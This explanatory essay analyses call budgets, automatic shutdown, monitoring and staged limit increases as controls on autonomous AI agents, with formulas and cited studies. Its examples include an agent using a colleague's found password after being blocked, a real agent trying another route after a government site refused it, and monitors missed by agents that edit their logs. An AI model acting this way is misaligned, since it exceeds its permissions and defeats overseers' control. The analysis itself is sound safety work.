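# Daily call budgets and automatic shutdown as limits on autonomous AI systems

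## What a daily call budget and an automatic shutdown are

A daily call budget is a cap on the number of requests that an autonomous AI system may send in one day. An automatic shutdown is a mechanism that stops the system without waiting for a human decision, either when the system reaches such a cap or when a person or program monitoring it raises an alarm. An operator can combine the two by starting a new system on a small budget, raising the budget in steps as the operator gains experience, and relying on the shutdown during hours when no person is monitoring the system. Operators commonly cap requests to control computing costs. Whether such caps also make an AI system safer depends largely on what a single request can do.

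### From one task to many calls

The systems in question are agents, programs in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions with little or no human input between them. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in network and computer operations, uses "agentic" in much the same way, for a system that tracks its state from step to step, selects tools and executes multi-step plans, possibly with human approval at some steps. For example, a program that takes a question, searches a database, finds the results inadequate and searches again is an agent, while a chatbot that answers a question and waits for the next one is not.

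The model inside an agent often runs on another company's computers. The agent's program reaches it through an API (application programming interface), which programs use where a person would use a web page. Each request the program sends through an API, to a model or to another outside service, is a call. Each call includes a credential, which is a key or password that lets the program use the service and determines whose budget the provider charges.

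One task takes many calls because the model only produces output. If the output names a search, the program runs the search and sends the results back to the model in another call. Bilal and colleagues give the example of a web service that becomes slow after a routine update. The agent has to look up the recent changes and the service's owner, query the logs and measurements, and propose a remedy such as undoing the update. If this takes two look-ups, three queries and one submitted proposal, the agent makes six requests to outside services. If the model chooses each request separately and then writes a closing report, there are also seven calls to the model, for a total of thirteen calls in a short, successful investigation.

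The total amount of text sent to the model grows faster than the number of calls. Often the model keeps no memory between calls, so the program sends the whole record of the task each time, with the latest result added. Providers measure and price this text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If the instructions take 2,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000, the fortieth call sends 41,000 tokens, and the forty calls together send 860,000. Real tasks can use far more. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a review of research on coding agents, cites trials on a set of very long programming tasks in which the average run used 27.2 million tokens.

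Calls are easy to limit because each one crosses a boundary between two programs. A counter at that boundary can count calls and refuse any beyond a fixed number, without any need to assess what the call is for. An operator can also set a daily budget in tokens or money, but it learns the exact amount a call used only when the model has finished its answer. The weakness of a call limit is that it counts all calls equally, even though one may send twenty times as much text as another, or delete a file that another only reads.

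### One operator and its three limits

Suppose a small company uses an AI agent to follow research on battery materials. The agent can make up to 500 calls a day in the first deployment phase, 2,000 in the second and 10,000 in the third. A deployment phase is a period of operation under fixed limits that ends with a decision to raise, keep or lower them.

In the first phase, a chemist gives the agent two questions at eight in the morning and goes into a meeting. The agent answers the first in 140 calls. On the second, a publisher's server returns a damaged file. The agent requests the file again, gets the same result, and keeps trying small variations of the request. At one call every five seconds, it reaches its limit after about 42 minutes. The counter blocks the next call, and the shutdown ends the agent's process. The chemist returns to one good answer, one unanswered question and a log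 that includes about 360 useless calls. In the third phase, the same fault could have continued until shortly before ten at night if nobody had checked.

On another day, the publisher's server blocks access to a paper, and at call 200 the agent starts trying a colleague's old password, which it found in a shared folder. A monitor, a person or program that watches what an agent does and raises an alarm, catches this at call 212, and the shutdown stops the agent at once. The detection delay is the time between the first attempt and the alarm, here one minute. Exposure is the number of calls, or the amount of harm, possible before the system stops, here a dozen calls. If the monitor had missed the attempts, the agent could have made about 300 more calls before its budget ran out in the first phase, and about 9,800 in the third.

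The operator's cap is a hard limit, which blocks further calls once the agent reaches it. Several similar controls do less. A spending alert sends a message at a set threshold but doesn't block calls. Throttling slows a system as it nears its limit. A rate limit caps calls per second or per minute, which restricts speed but not the total over a long period. At twelve calls a minute, the pace of the agent above, a program running nonstop makes 17,280 calls in a day.

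### Budget, schedule, monitor and shutdown

The arrangement has four parts, and an operator could install any one of them alone. The budget adds a limit that holds even when nobody has noticed that something is wrong, which matters because monitoring fails in known ways. Chetan Arora of Monash University, interviewed in The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash* (October 2026), expects current monitoring to miss slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic, coordination visible only across a group of agents, agents that edit their own activity logs, and authorised tools used in unintended ways. Slow attempts still use up calls, and so does a group of agents if its members share one budget. The budget helps less with the other two, because an agent that can edit its logs may also be able to edit a badly placed counter, and misusing an authorised tool may take only a few calls.

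The monitor, unlike the counter, takes account of what a call is for. The counter recorded the first attempt with the stolen password only as call number 200. Arora's own example is an OpenAI agent that was gathering public data on medical spending. It was refused access by an Australian government website and tried another way in. He argues that a monitor should treat a refusal followed by a new attempt as a warning sign. This is possible only if the operator has specified what the agent may and may not do, and Arora thinks many organisations have not.

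The schedule of increases ties the budget to what the operator has learned about the system. A permanent cap of 500 would keep exposure small but would also keep the agent from doing any large job. A cap of 10,000 from the first day would give the operator its greatest exposure when it knows least about the system. The schedule's value depends on the review behind each increase. If a manager raises the cap every month without reading the logs, the increases reflect little more than the passage of time. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), a proposal for controlling agents in companies, treats the capacity of human reviewers as part of the control system, because teams with too many low-risk cases to review start to bypass the check or approve mechanically.

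The automatic shutdown stops the program when it reaches a limit or triggers an alarm, so nobody has to be awake to respond to an alarm at night. It also goes further than refusing calls, since a program whose calls fail may still be running code on the operator's own machines. As a gentler version, *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends automatically reducing autonomy when measurements cross a threshold, for instance by pausing the tools that act on the outside world or by switching the agent to a simulation.

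Some deployed agents lack even a documented manual stop. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of them, but none for four others that execute tasks autonomously. On some enterprise platforms, the only options are to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. Twelve of the 30 agents offer no usage monitoring or only notify users when they reach the rate limit.

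Shutting down a system does not undo what it has already done, such as sending an email. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) notes that when an agent has modified itself, an operator can restore its earlier configuration, but irreversible effects outside the system remain.

### Limiting the bill and limiting the system

An operator may want a call budget to limit spending or to limit what a system can do unsupervised. Most published practice is concerned with spending. For example, *Agent cost governance and continuous optimization*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, recommends budgets per reasoning cycle, per task and per day, with automatic cutoffs. These are meant to stop agents that reason in circles, and sudden surges in tool calls, before they cost much. AWS claims no safety benefit for the budgets.

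The mechanism suits this purpose because the total bill is the sum of what each call costs. If no call can cost more than ten cents, 500 calls cannot cost more than fifty dollars, whatever the agent does with them. Harm adds up this way only sometimes, such as when an agent copies private records one at a time or sends unwanted messages. In those cases, the cap limits harm much as it limits spending. But 9,000 calls that read public papers may do no harm, while a single call that deletes a shared database may do all the harm the operator feared. Any cap that lets the agent work also allows that single call.

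Controlling cost and limiting damage also require different responses when an agent nears its limit. AWS prefers gradual throttling and approval steps to what it calls "binary shutdown", so that agents keep completing tasks at a lower rate. This makes sense for controlling cost, because stopping a task halfway wastes the money already spent on it. If an agent is doing damage, throttling gives people more time to notice but lets the damage continue. Operators controlling cost can also usually assume that overuse is accidental. But a budget may not stop an agent that responds to a refused call by looking for another route, because a second credential may come with a second budget.

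Bhati, who regards autonomy as "a budgeted privilege", keeps the two purposes apart in a formula. The operator should choose the plan *p* that maximises

E[V(p)] − λC(p) − μE[L(p)] − νH(p),

where V is the value of work that passes its checks, C the cost in money and computing, L the loss from failures and H the human attention that the plan requires. E stands for an expected value, and the operator chooses the weights λ, μ and ν. Mandatory security rules lie outside the trade-off, so a valuable plan cannot buy an exemption from them. A cap on calls acts on C directly. It reduces L only to the extent that failures need many calls. Bhati offers the formula as a proposal and reports no test of it.

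Some designs use different units for the different purposes. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security framework for agents that manage clusters of computers, gives each agent and each session budgets for tokens, spending, and the number of tool calls and changes made within a period of time. A budget for changes comes closer to measuring possible harm, because reading does not use it up. The framework does not rely on budgets for the gravest actions, and it denies deletions in live systems however much budget remains.

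### The scale of present use

Too many AI agents are already running for people to check every action. By the AI company Anthropic's own count, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026 on its most-used internal platform. Anthropic published the figure in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post that proposes public measures of AI-led research, oversight of agents and use of computing power. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* both report the number.

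Anthropic also analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. If both figures cover the same agents, each of the 30,000 places in that workforce averaged roughly 1,100 decisions a day, which is between the invented operator's first and second limits. The comparison is rough because a decision may not equal one call. A cap on each agent does little to limit a large fleet, since 30,000 agents with 500 calls each could still make 15 million calls a day.

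The longest stretches of unattended work have also grown. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code, its programming agent, works on a turn before returning control to the user. Most turn lengths hardly changed between October 2025 and January 2026, but the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. At one call every five seconds, an agent makes 540 calls in 45 minutes, more than the invented operator allows its agent in a whole day of the first phase.

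No published plan appears to join all four parts, with a daily number for each phase. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* comes close. It puts a modified agent through a trial in which the operator can cap tool calls, running time and resources. If the trial fails, it restores the old version, but if the trial succeeds, it adopts the new one permanently instead of moving it to a second, higher cap. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* includes budgets, and grades autonomy by whether the agent works in a development, staging or live environment. *VeriWeave Govern* has phases, but they differ in how strictly the controls apply. Bilal and colleagues propose a contract that attaches an execution budget, independent checks and duties to reverse failed changes to each level of autonomy, but they call it their own synthesis, not tested practice. Anyone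 who wants to judge the whole arrangement therefore has to study its parts and account for how they affect each other. For example, with a higher budget, an agent can make more calls that a slow monitor might miss.

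## What a limit on calls can and cannot bound

An agent that has started to misbehave stops when it runs out of calls or when a person or program notices and stops it, whichever happens first. Its exposure, measured in calls, is therefore

N = min(B, r × (D + S)),

where B is what remains of the day's budget, r is the number of calls the agent makes per minute, D is the detection delay in minutes, and S is the time from the alarm until the agent has actually stopped. An automatic shutdown brings S close to zero. It does nothing about D.

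### Insurance against slow detection

Suppose an agent starts misbehaving with its full budget of 2,000 calls left and makes 50 calls a minute, which would use up the budget in 40 minutes. If the monitor raises an alarm after 25 minutes and the operator needs another five to stop the agent, it will have made 1,500 calls, and the budget makes no difference. If nobody notices for a day, the budget stops the agent at 2,000 calls instead of the 72,000 it could have made. The budget therefore limits this agent only when detecting and stopping the misbehaviour takes longer than 40 minutes.

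A daily call budget protects against slow detection, so its value depends on how often detection is slow. Suppose the monitor and operator stop nine incidents in ten within half an hour but miss the tenth for a whole day. Without a budget, the average exposure is 0.9 × 1,500 + 0.1 × 72,000, or 8,550 calls. A budget of 2,000 reduces the average to 1,550, and a budget of 10,000 reduces it to 2,350. Raising the budget from 2,000 to 10,000 adds only 800 calls to the average and changes nothing in nine incidents out of ten, but in the tenth the agent makes five times as many calls.

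Detection can take much longer than a day. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) audits 22 incident reports. In one, an OpenAI agent reached an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June 2026, and the company detected this 54 days later, on 11 August. The agent may not have been running all that time, but such a long delay matters if the budget renews daily. The formula holds only if an agent that reaches its limit stays off until a person restarts it. If the counter simply resets at midnight, a daily budget of 2,000 calls allows 108,000 calls in 54 days. Even with one reset, an agent that goes wrong at 11:40 p.m. with 1,000 calls left can use them all by midnight and then make 2,000 more. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026), which proposes a way to limit the lasting harm that groups of agents can do, makes the general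 point that short budget periods bound bursts, while longer ones bound drawn-out campaigns.

A rate limit caps a different term of the formula, r. At 10 calls a minute instead of 50, the agent that the operator stopped after half an hour would have made 300 calls instead of 1,500. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, guidance from the software security non-profit OWASP, lists rate limiting among the measures that will not prevent damaging actions but can reduce the damage, since having fewer such actions in a given period gives monitoring more opportunity to discover them. A daily budget doesn't slow the agent down, but it still limits the day's calls if nobody discovers the problem.

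### From calls to expected harm

Expected harm is exposure multiplied by the chance that a call does harm and by the average size of that harm. If an agent makes 2,000 calls, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a $50 loss, the expected loss is $100, and halving the budget halves it.

When calls differ, the operator can multiply each call's chance of failure by the consequence of that failure and add up the results. In *CASEL*, a method for deciding which agent actions need checking, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out that this sum is valid even if the failures are not independent. It still holds when one mistake makes the next more likely, as long as each call's chance of failure accounts for this.

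But very different risks can have the same expected loss. Suppose that each of the 2,000 calls instead has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $50,000 loss. The expected loss is still $100 a day. In the first case, the agent causes a couple of small losses on a typical day, and they rarely total even $500. In the second, it causes no loss on most days but costs the operator $50,000 once every 500 days on average. Halving the budget would make the $50,000 loss half as frequent but would not reduce its size.

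A call budget is a weak bound on harm when one call can do most of the damage. If a call can lose at most $50, a budget of 2,000 calls limits the loss to $100,000, but an agent that can delete the company's only customer database can do so with a budget of one. Budgets bound harm well in situations that Paul Christiano's essay *low stakes alignment*, which is about training AI systems rather than budgets, describes as low-stakes. In these situations, no handful of decisions matters much, so only average behaviour over a long period counts.

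In a high-stakes setting, a budget can still reduce the chance that the agent ever makes the disastrous call. Bouke gives a formula for this. Let e be the chance that any one attempt produces an effect outside the agent's permitted scope, and h the chance that it ends the run for any reason, including such an effect, successful completion, the agent giving up or a monitor stopping it. If both stay constant, the chance of an out-of-scope effect within K attempts is

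F(K) = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K].

If each call is one attempt, e is one in 10,000 and nothing else ends the run, then h equals e, and the chance is 4.9% with a budget of 500 calls, 18% with 2,000 and 63% with 10,000. If each call also has a one-in-1,000 chance of ending the run harmlessly, the three figures fall to 3.8%, 8.1% and 9.1%, and no budget can raise the chance above 9.1%. A budget therefore reduces risk most for an agent that never stops by itself. For one that usually finishes or stops by itself, raising an already large budget adds little risk.

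These results assume that the chances stay constant, which an operator can't take for granted. Bouke warns that an agent's behaviour may depend on how many attempts it has left, in which case a rate measured under one budget does not carry over to another. An operator therefore may not be able to justify a budget of 10,000 calls by experience with 500.

Averages also mislead when an attacker chooses where the violations occur. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) tested a safeguard that limits the overall rate of violations across the fields, or separate pieces of information, in an agent's tool calls. With a permitted rate of 10%, violations came to only 2.9% of all fields, yet the safeguard let through every field that the attackers had targeted. The many harmless fields kept the average low, just as thousands of harmless calls can make an agent's average call look safe.

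One response is to budget for bad outcomes instead of average ones. The system in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) estimates how harmful a proposed step could be in the worst cases and compares that estimate with its remaining risk budget. If the step would exceed the budget, the system looks for another. If the step would use up the budget exactly, the system carries it out and then ends the task. This rule can block a dangerous first step, which a call counter never does, but it depends on a good estimate of rare events.

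### Many agents and one total

When each agent has its own call limit, the fleet's total is bounded only by the sum of those limits, which grows as agents are added. To keep fifty agents within 2,000 calls a day through individual limits alone, the operator would have to limit each one to 40, enough for about three of the thirteen-call investigations in the web-service example. An operator may therefore set the individual limits far higher and rely on the agents not all being busy at once.

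That assumption fails when the agents react to the same event. Mohammadi gives the example of fifty purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000, at a company that tolerates $250,000 of total exposure per trading day. On ordinary days, the agents buy at different times and stay within that total. Then a supplier's price alert gives all of them a reason to buy at once. Five maximum-size orders reach the company's limit, and fifty come to $2.5 million. Every order passes its own check, but in Mohammadi's simulation the company's exposure averages 2.4 times the tolerated total.

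There is some evidence that agents react alike. Mohammadi analysed records from AgentDojo, a public test in which an attacker plants instructions in material that agents read. On average, a single planted instruction led 84% of the agents that encountered it to take the same outside action, even though they had different tasks. The agents were in separate test runs, so they acted alike without coordinating.

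Shared causes of failure can make incidents rarer but larger without changing the expected number of agents involved. Bouke's formula gives an agent making 500 calls a 4.9% chance of causing an out-of-scope effect. If fifty such agents are independent, the chance that at least one causes such an effect is 1 − (1 − 0.049)^50, or about 92%. If they all succeed or fail together, the chance is 4.9%, but all fifty cause the effect at once. The expected number of agents involved is about 2.4 in both cases. An operator with closely correlated agents could go for weeks without an incident and take this as evidence that the individual limits work.

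The operator needs a counter that all the agents share to bound the total. Mohammadi's design checks each action against the limits for the agent, its workflow and the whole organisation, and refuses the action if it would exceed any of them. The individual limits are still useful because, without them, one runaway agent could use up the day's budget for all fifty.

### Plain counts and weighted counts

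The best argument for counting every call as one is that nobody has to interpret the calls. The counter works the same way whether the agent has misunderstood its task, encountered a faulty server, followed an attacker's instructions or set out to deceive its operator. A monitor needs some idea of what misbehaviour looks like, but a call limit also covers failures that nobody foresaw. An outsider can check that the limit was kept by comparing it with the log.

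A count can also guarantee that an agent stops. Bilal and colleagues want stopping rules that a machine can enforce without interpretation. They say such rules are sure to end a task if the counters only rise, the limits are finite, and reaching a limit triggers the stop. A call budget meets these conditions within a day if it covers every kind of call. If it covers only calls to outside tools, an agent that keeps making plans without carrying them out may never reach the limit.

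The best argument against a plain count of calls is that it ignores the consequences of each call. In Mohammadi's purchasing example, cancelling a draft order, completing an order and signing a long-term contract could each take one call. A limit suited to cancelling drafts would allow a ruinous number of contracts, while one suited to signing contracts would leave the agents hardly able to work. A tight limit may even favour more dangerous actions, since one request that deletes a thousand records uses less of the budget than a thousand separate deletions.

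*Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (Silva, 2026) describes a simulation in which five agents defended a computer network for 500 steps, which capped how much they could do. They could restore a compromised machine, but this took it offline for a while. Silva considered 50 restorations acceptable. Agents trained only to defend the network averaged between 311 and 430, depending on the training method, so they stayed within the step limit but caused six to nearly nine times the acceptable disruption.

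The usual reply is to keep the counter but count dangerous calls more heavily, though a daily budget could still allow many of them. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) assigns tools a risk penalty of 0, 1 or 4, according to whether their effects are reversible, whether outsiders can see them and whether they transfer anything of value. The highest penalty is 4 so that one high-risk step outweighs two medium-risk ones. These penalties steer an agent towards safer routes to its goal, but a daily budget of 2,000 points would still allow 500 high-risk actions at 4 points each.

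With separate budgets, designers don't have to express every harm in one unit. Silva allows 50 restorations, 10 responses without visible evidence of an attack and 20 disruptions to the firewall. An agent can't use spare capacity in one category to exceed the limit in another, as it could with a single total. Bilal and colleagues similarly propose separate limits on tool use, tokens and time, and on the risk that a change breaks a rule.

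Weighting calls requires more judgement than simply counting them. Somebody has to set the weights, and the agent must not be able to choose its own. In Mohammadi's design, a trusted program identifies each action from the tool and request involved, and charges anything it can't identify at the highest matching rate. Even then, the budget strictly bounds only the sum of the charges. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a budget also bounds expected harm, but only if every charge is at least as large as the true expected harm of that call. An estimate that is right on average doesn't satisfy this condition, because it will be too low for some calls. Charges for each tool also miss harm that arises from a sequence of calls, as *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* acknowledges. For example, reading a customer list and sending an email may both deserve low weights, but doing one after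 the other can leak the list.

Zhang and colleagues also found that a cumulative risk budget can make seriously harmful actions more likely. In their simulation, a system that chose checks for each action based on that action's risk allowed a seriously harmful action in 7.02% of runs. When they added a risk budget and held computing cost constant, the figure rose to 11.82%. Once the budget was full, the system used its checks on whatever actions came late in the run, which were often low-risk. This budget triggered extra checks rather than shutting the agent down, and the simulation assumed how well each check works. The result is still evidence against using the day's running total to decide which calls to check.

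For the most serious actions, weighting calls amounts to deciding whether to permit them. A call that could destroy a company's only customer database should carry a weight larger than the whole daily budget, which means the agent can never make it. The operator could ban the call more simply by withholding the credential it requires.

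## How the first limit is set and when it can be raised

An operator has almost no record of a new agent's behaviour before it starts work, so the operator has to base the first daily limit on other facts, such as the number of calls the job takes, the loss the operator could absorb in a day, or the number of calls that people can review. For later increases, the operator also has the agent's record and has to decide how much weight to give a record without incidents.

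### Three ways to choose the first number

The simplest method is to measure normal use and add a margin. Suppose the battery-materials company runs its agent on twenty typical questions while the chemist watches, and nineteen of them take 210 calls or fewer. At two questions a day, that comes to 420 calls, and a margin of about 20% brings the limit to 500. This limit suits cost control because it stops a runaway loop soon after it exceeds normal use. But it doesn't account for what the calls can do, and an agent that wastes calls during the trial ends up with a higher limit.

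An operator more worried about losses can set the limit by dividing the loss it would tolerate in a day by the most that one call can cost. If it would tolerate losing $400 and no call costs more than 50 cents, the limit is 800 calls. Dividing by the average cost could allow much larger losses. If the average were 5 cents, the limit would be 8,000 calls, and an agent that made only 50-cent calls could spend $4,000.

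The limit depends on the most expensive call the agent can make. If it can also buy papers at $40 each, the same $400 allows only ten calls a day. The company can set a separate cap of three purchases a day, which leaves $280, enough for 560 other calls at $0.50 each.

The remaining method sets the limit by how much of the agent's work people can check. If the chemist has 50 minutes a day for the log and needs 30 seconds per entry, the limit is 100 calls a day. The company could keep a limit of 500 by having the chemist read every fifth entry, but the chemist would then miss an isolated bad call four times out of five. The number of calls is also a poor measure of reviewing effort. Bhati cites Google's finding that authors spend about 60 minutes actively working on an average code change between sending it for review and submitting it. An agent might produce such a change in 20 calls or in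 2,000.

The three methods correspond to Bhati's three budgets for an agent's autonomy: money, risk and human attention. Bhati would allow only what fits within all three, so the operator should use the smallest of the three numbers. For the company, these are 500, 560 and either 100 or 500, depending on whether the chemist reads everything.

### What a clean phase shows

Suppose the agent makes all 500 calls a day for 14 days and causes no serious event. After these 7,000 calls, the company wants to raise the limit to 2,000 a day.

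If each call independently has the same chance p of causing a serious event, the chance of n clean calls in a row is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Any higher rate would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), a proposal for controlling agents' actions, uses the exact version to replace a rule that let an agent act unattended after ten clean approvals, since ten clean trials can't rule out a failure rate of 26%.

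For 7,000 calls, the bound is about one event in 2,333 calls. That would mean about 0.21 events a day at 500 calls a day, and about 0.86 a day, or six a week, at 2,000 calls a day.

This is the upper end of what the evidence allows, and the agent may be far safer. But a fortnight without an event doesn't reliably separate a safe agent from a mediocre one. An agent that causes one event in 1,000 calls would almost certainly have failed the trial, but one that causes an event in 10,000 calls had about an even chance of passing. At 2,000 calls a day, that second agent would cause an event every five days on average.

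The result can be stated for any starting limit. If the agent makes B calls a day for T clean days, the bound is 3/(BT) events per call. After a k-fold increase it makes kB calls a day, so the bound on events per day is

kB × 3/(BT) = 3k/T.

A smaller starting limit B gives the agent fewer chances to do harm but produces proportionally less evidence, so B cancels out. Two operators who quadruple their limits after 14 clean days can each rule out only rates above 0.86 events a day, even if one started at 50 calls a day and the other at 5,000. Starting small still limits the harm done during the trial. An agent that causes one event in 1,000 calls would cause about seven in a fortnight at 500 calls a day, and about 70 at 5,000.

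The factor k has to be calculated from the calls the agent actually makes, not from its limits. If the agent used only 250 of its 500 allowed calls a day and uses all 2,000 after the limit is raised, k is eight instead of four, and the bound doubles to 1.7 events a day.

Showing that an event is rare takes many calls. To support a claim of at most one event in 100 days at 2,000 calls a day, the company has to show a rate no higher than one in 200,000 calls. By the rule of three, this takes 600,000 calls without an event, or 1,200 days at the first limit of 500 calls a day. It would take only 300 days at 2,000 calls a day, but the company would have to raise the limit before it had the evidence to justify doing so.

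The bound levels off if the limit keeps rising. Suppose the company doubles the limit after every 30 clean days. After the first increase, the bound is 0.2 events a day. Even if the company counts every clean call since the start, the bound only approaches 0.1, or one event in ten days, because the limit grows as fast as the evidence. The company has to slow or stop the increases to get below that.

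The bound assumes that someone would have noticed any serious event. If reviewers and monitors catch only a share d of such events, the bound becomes 3/(dn). If reviewers read every fifth log entry and there is no other means of detection, the bound rises from 0.86 events a day to 4.3. Events discovered after this phase ends are also missing from the count, and the 54-day detection delay in the OpenAI incident was almost four times the length of the phase.

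### When the calls are not independent

The rule of three also assumes that future calls will resemble past ones and that the outcomes of calls are independent. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* concedes that an agent's trials are neither independent nor drawn from the actions the operator wants to permit.

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines how AI developers report evaluations with few or no failures, and warns against counting repeated attempts at a task as independent trials. One OpenAI result is based on repeated runs of a single task. In a report on Google's Gemini, a challenge counts as solved if at least one of 5 to 30 attempts succeeds, and the number of attempts varies with the challenge's difficulty.

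The company has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its agent answered 28 questions in 14 days, so if failures depend on the question, the company has 28 trials instead of 7,000. This alone hardly changes the daily bound, because quadrupling the limit also quadruples the number of questions. Counting by question does matter if the 28 questions were variations on four, because four trials without a failure can't rule out a 50% failure rate on the next new kind of question.

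A higher limit also lets in new tasks. An agent that stops at 500 calls never finishes a job that needs 1,500, so the first phase provides no evidence about such jobs. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) deals with a related problem, deciding which of an AI system's answers an organisation can release without human review. Experts grade answers from a pilot, and the method selects a release rule π so that

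P(b(π) ≤ α r(π)) ≥ 1 − δ,

where r is the share of tasks on which the rule releases an answer and b the share on which it releases a wrong one. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, no more than a fraction α of the released answers are wrong. The guarantee requires grades for the answers that each candidate rule would actually release, and the pilot collects these by assigning thresholds to tasks at random. An operator could borrow the idea by letting a few randomly chosen tasks run to 2,000 calls under full review before raising the limit for the rest.

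An agent's behaviour may also change with its opportunities. If the agent comes across a colleague's password only after 600 calls, an operator who limits it to 500 won't see what it would do with the password. Review also limits what the operator can learn. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out that a clean record reflects how often the agent fails under review, while the operator needs to know how often it would fail without review.

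Running many agents for a short time doesn't solve the problem. Fifty agents with 500 calls each make 25,000 calls in a day, but if they use the same model and meet the same conditions, those calls provide much less evidence than 25,000 independent ones. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) met this difficulty in *The CASE Framework* when they had one AI model classify reports of agent failures twice, with differently worded instructions. The two passes agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Agreement fell to 0.64 when they gave the original instructions to a model from another company, because the earlier agreement had partly reflected the shared model.

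### Evidence from before the first call

Operators rarely start with no evidence, and earlier evidence can justify a faster increase. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) makes the mathematical case for extending operation gradually, with self-driving vehicles as its example. It calculates how much longer a system can operate with, say, a 95% chance of no mishap, rather than trying to prove a very low accident rate. If nothing goes wrong during that period, the additional experience justifies a longer one.

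Their method starts with a prior probability P that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. If it does have such a fault, they assume nothing about how often the fault shows itself. Let x be the chance that a faulty system would have survived the operation so far without a mishap. The chance of surviving a further h times as much operation is then

[P + (1 − P)x^(h+1)] / [P + (1 − P)x].

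The calculation uses whichever x makes this smallest, so the answer holds in the worst case. The table applies the results for 95% confidence to the company's 7,000 clean calls.

| Prior probability of no fault | Further operation, as a multiple of past operation | Further calls | Days at 2,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 1,400 | 0.7 |
| 72% | 0.5 | 3,500 | 1.75 |
| 82% | 1 | 7,000 | 3.5 |
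| 88% | 2 | 14,000 | 7 |
| 92% | 5 | 35,000 | 17.5 |
| 95% | 100 | 700,000 | 350 |

With a prior of 92%, the company could run the agent at 2,000 calls a day for 17 days. If those days were clean too, its record of 41,000 calls would be enough to run the agent for 20 days at 10,000 calls a day. Under the rule of three, the same fortnight could not rule out an event almost every day at 2,000 calls a day. The difference comes entirely from the prior, and Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that their reasoning "does not create evidence out of thin air". In the last row, the prior is already as high as the confidence the company wants, and the clean fortnight adds almost nothing.

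The main question is therefore whether an operator can justify 92%. Bishop and colleagues consider a high prior plausible for simple, thoroughly checked safety mechanisms in controlled places such as mines and factories, but not for the complex, learned system that drives a car on public roads. An agent that chooses its own actions on the open web is more like the car. The company might have that much confidence in a small program that blocks every purchase above $40, but not in the agent's judgement about what to buy.

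If an operator can't claim that the rate is zero, it can sometimes claim that the rate is very low, and the table still roughly holds if that rate adds little risk over the period. Over 35,000 calls, a rate of one in ten million adds about 0.35 percentage points of risk, and a rate of one in a million adds about 3.5, which is most of the 5% the company was prepared to accept.

Even careful prior assessments can be wrong. Bishop and colleagues recall that early Space Shuttle software had a one-in-67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. In a separate paper, *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini give the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as further examples of badly mistaken assessments.

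Well-founded prior evidence can greatly reduce the testing needed, but ruling out rare events usually remains hard. A company needs 275 million miles of driving without a death to show with 95% confidence that its self-driving cars cause no more deaths per mile than average American drivers. According to Bishop and colleagues, it would still need 69 million if it were already 90% confident that its cars were a hundred times safer than those drivers.

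Counting near misses can provide evidence faster, because they are more common than serious events. Suppose the company counts every attempt to use a forbidden credential, including failed attempts, and knows that at most one near miss in ten becomes a serious event. If it sees no near misses in 7,000 calls, the upper bound on serious events at 2,000 calls a day falls from 0.86 to 0.086 per day. If it sees seven, it should expect about one serious event every five days at the new limit, even though none occurred during the phase. Both conclusions depend on the one-in-ten ratio, which a new operator is unlikely to know.

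A well-known measure of near misses in self-driving car tests is the number of disengagements, when a human driver takes over from the software. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, studied 51 months of disengagements from Waymo's tests on public roads, during which the company kept updating its software. They used several statistical models of the trend rather than trusting one, checked how accurate each one's forecasts had been, and used the results to improve later forecasts. An agent's operator could likewise predict the number of near misses in the next phase and treat a bad prediction as a reason to delay raising the limit.

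The *CUBICS* method (2026) combines tests, field data and near misses to estimate the reliability of safety-relevant AI components, with a separate failure rate for each situation. Separate estimates show how little evidence there is about rare actions. If only 30 of the 7,000 calls were purchases, the record can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 10% for purchases.

### Error budgets

Agents on ordinary work make mistakes, so a rule that demands a clean record may never permit an increase. Telukunta and colleagues propose a rule that tolerates some errors. They take the idea of an error budget from site reliability engineering, the practice of keeping large online services running, and apply it to agents' decisions:

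allowed errors = (1 − target) × number of decisions.

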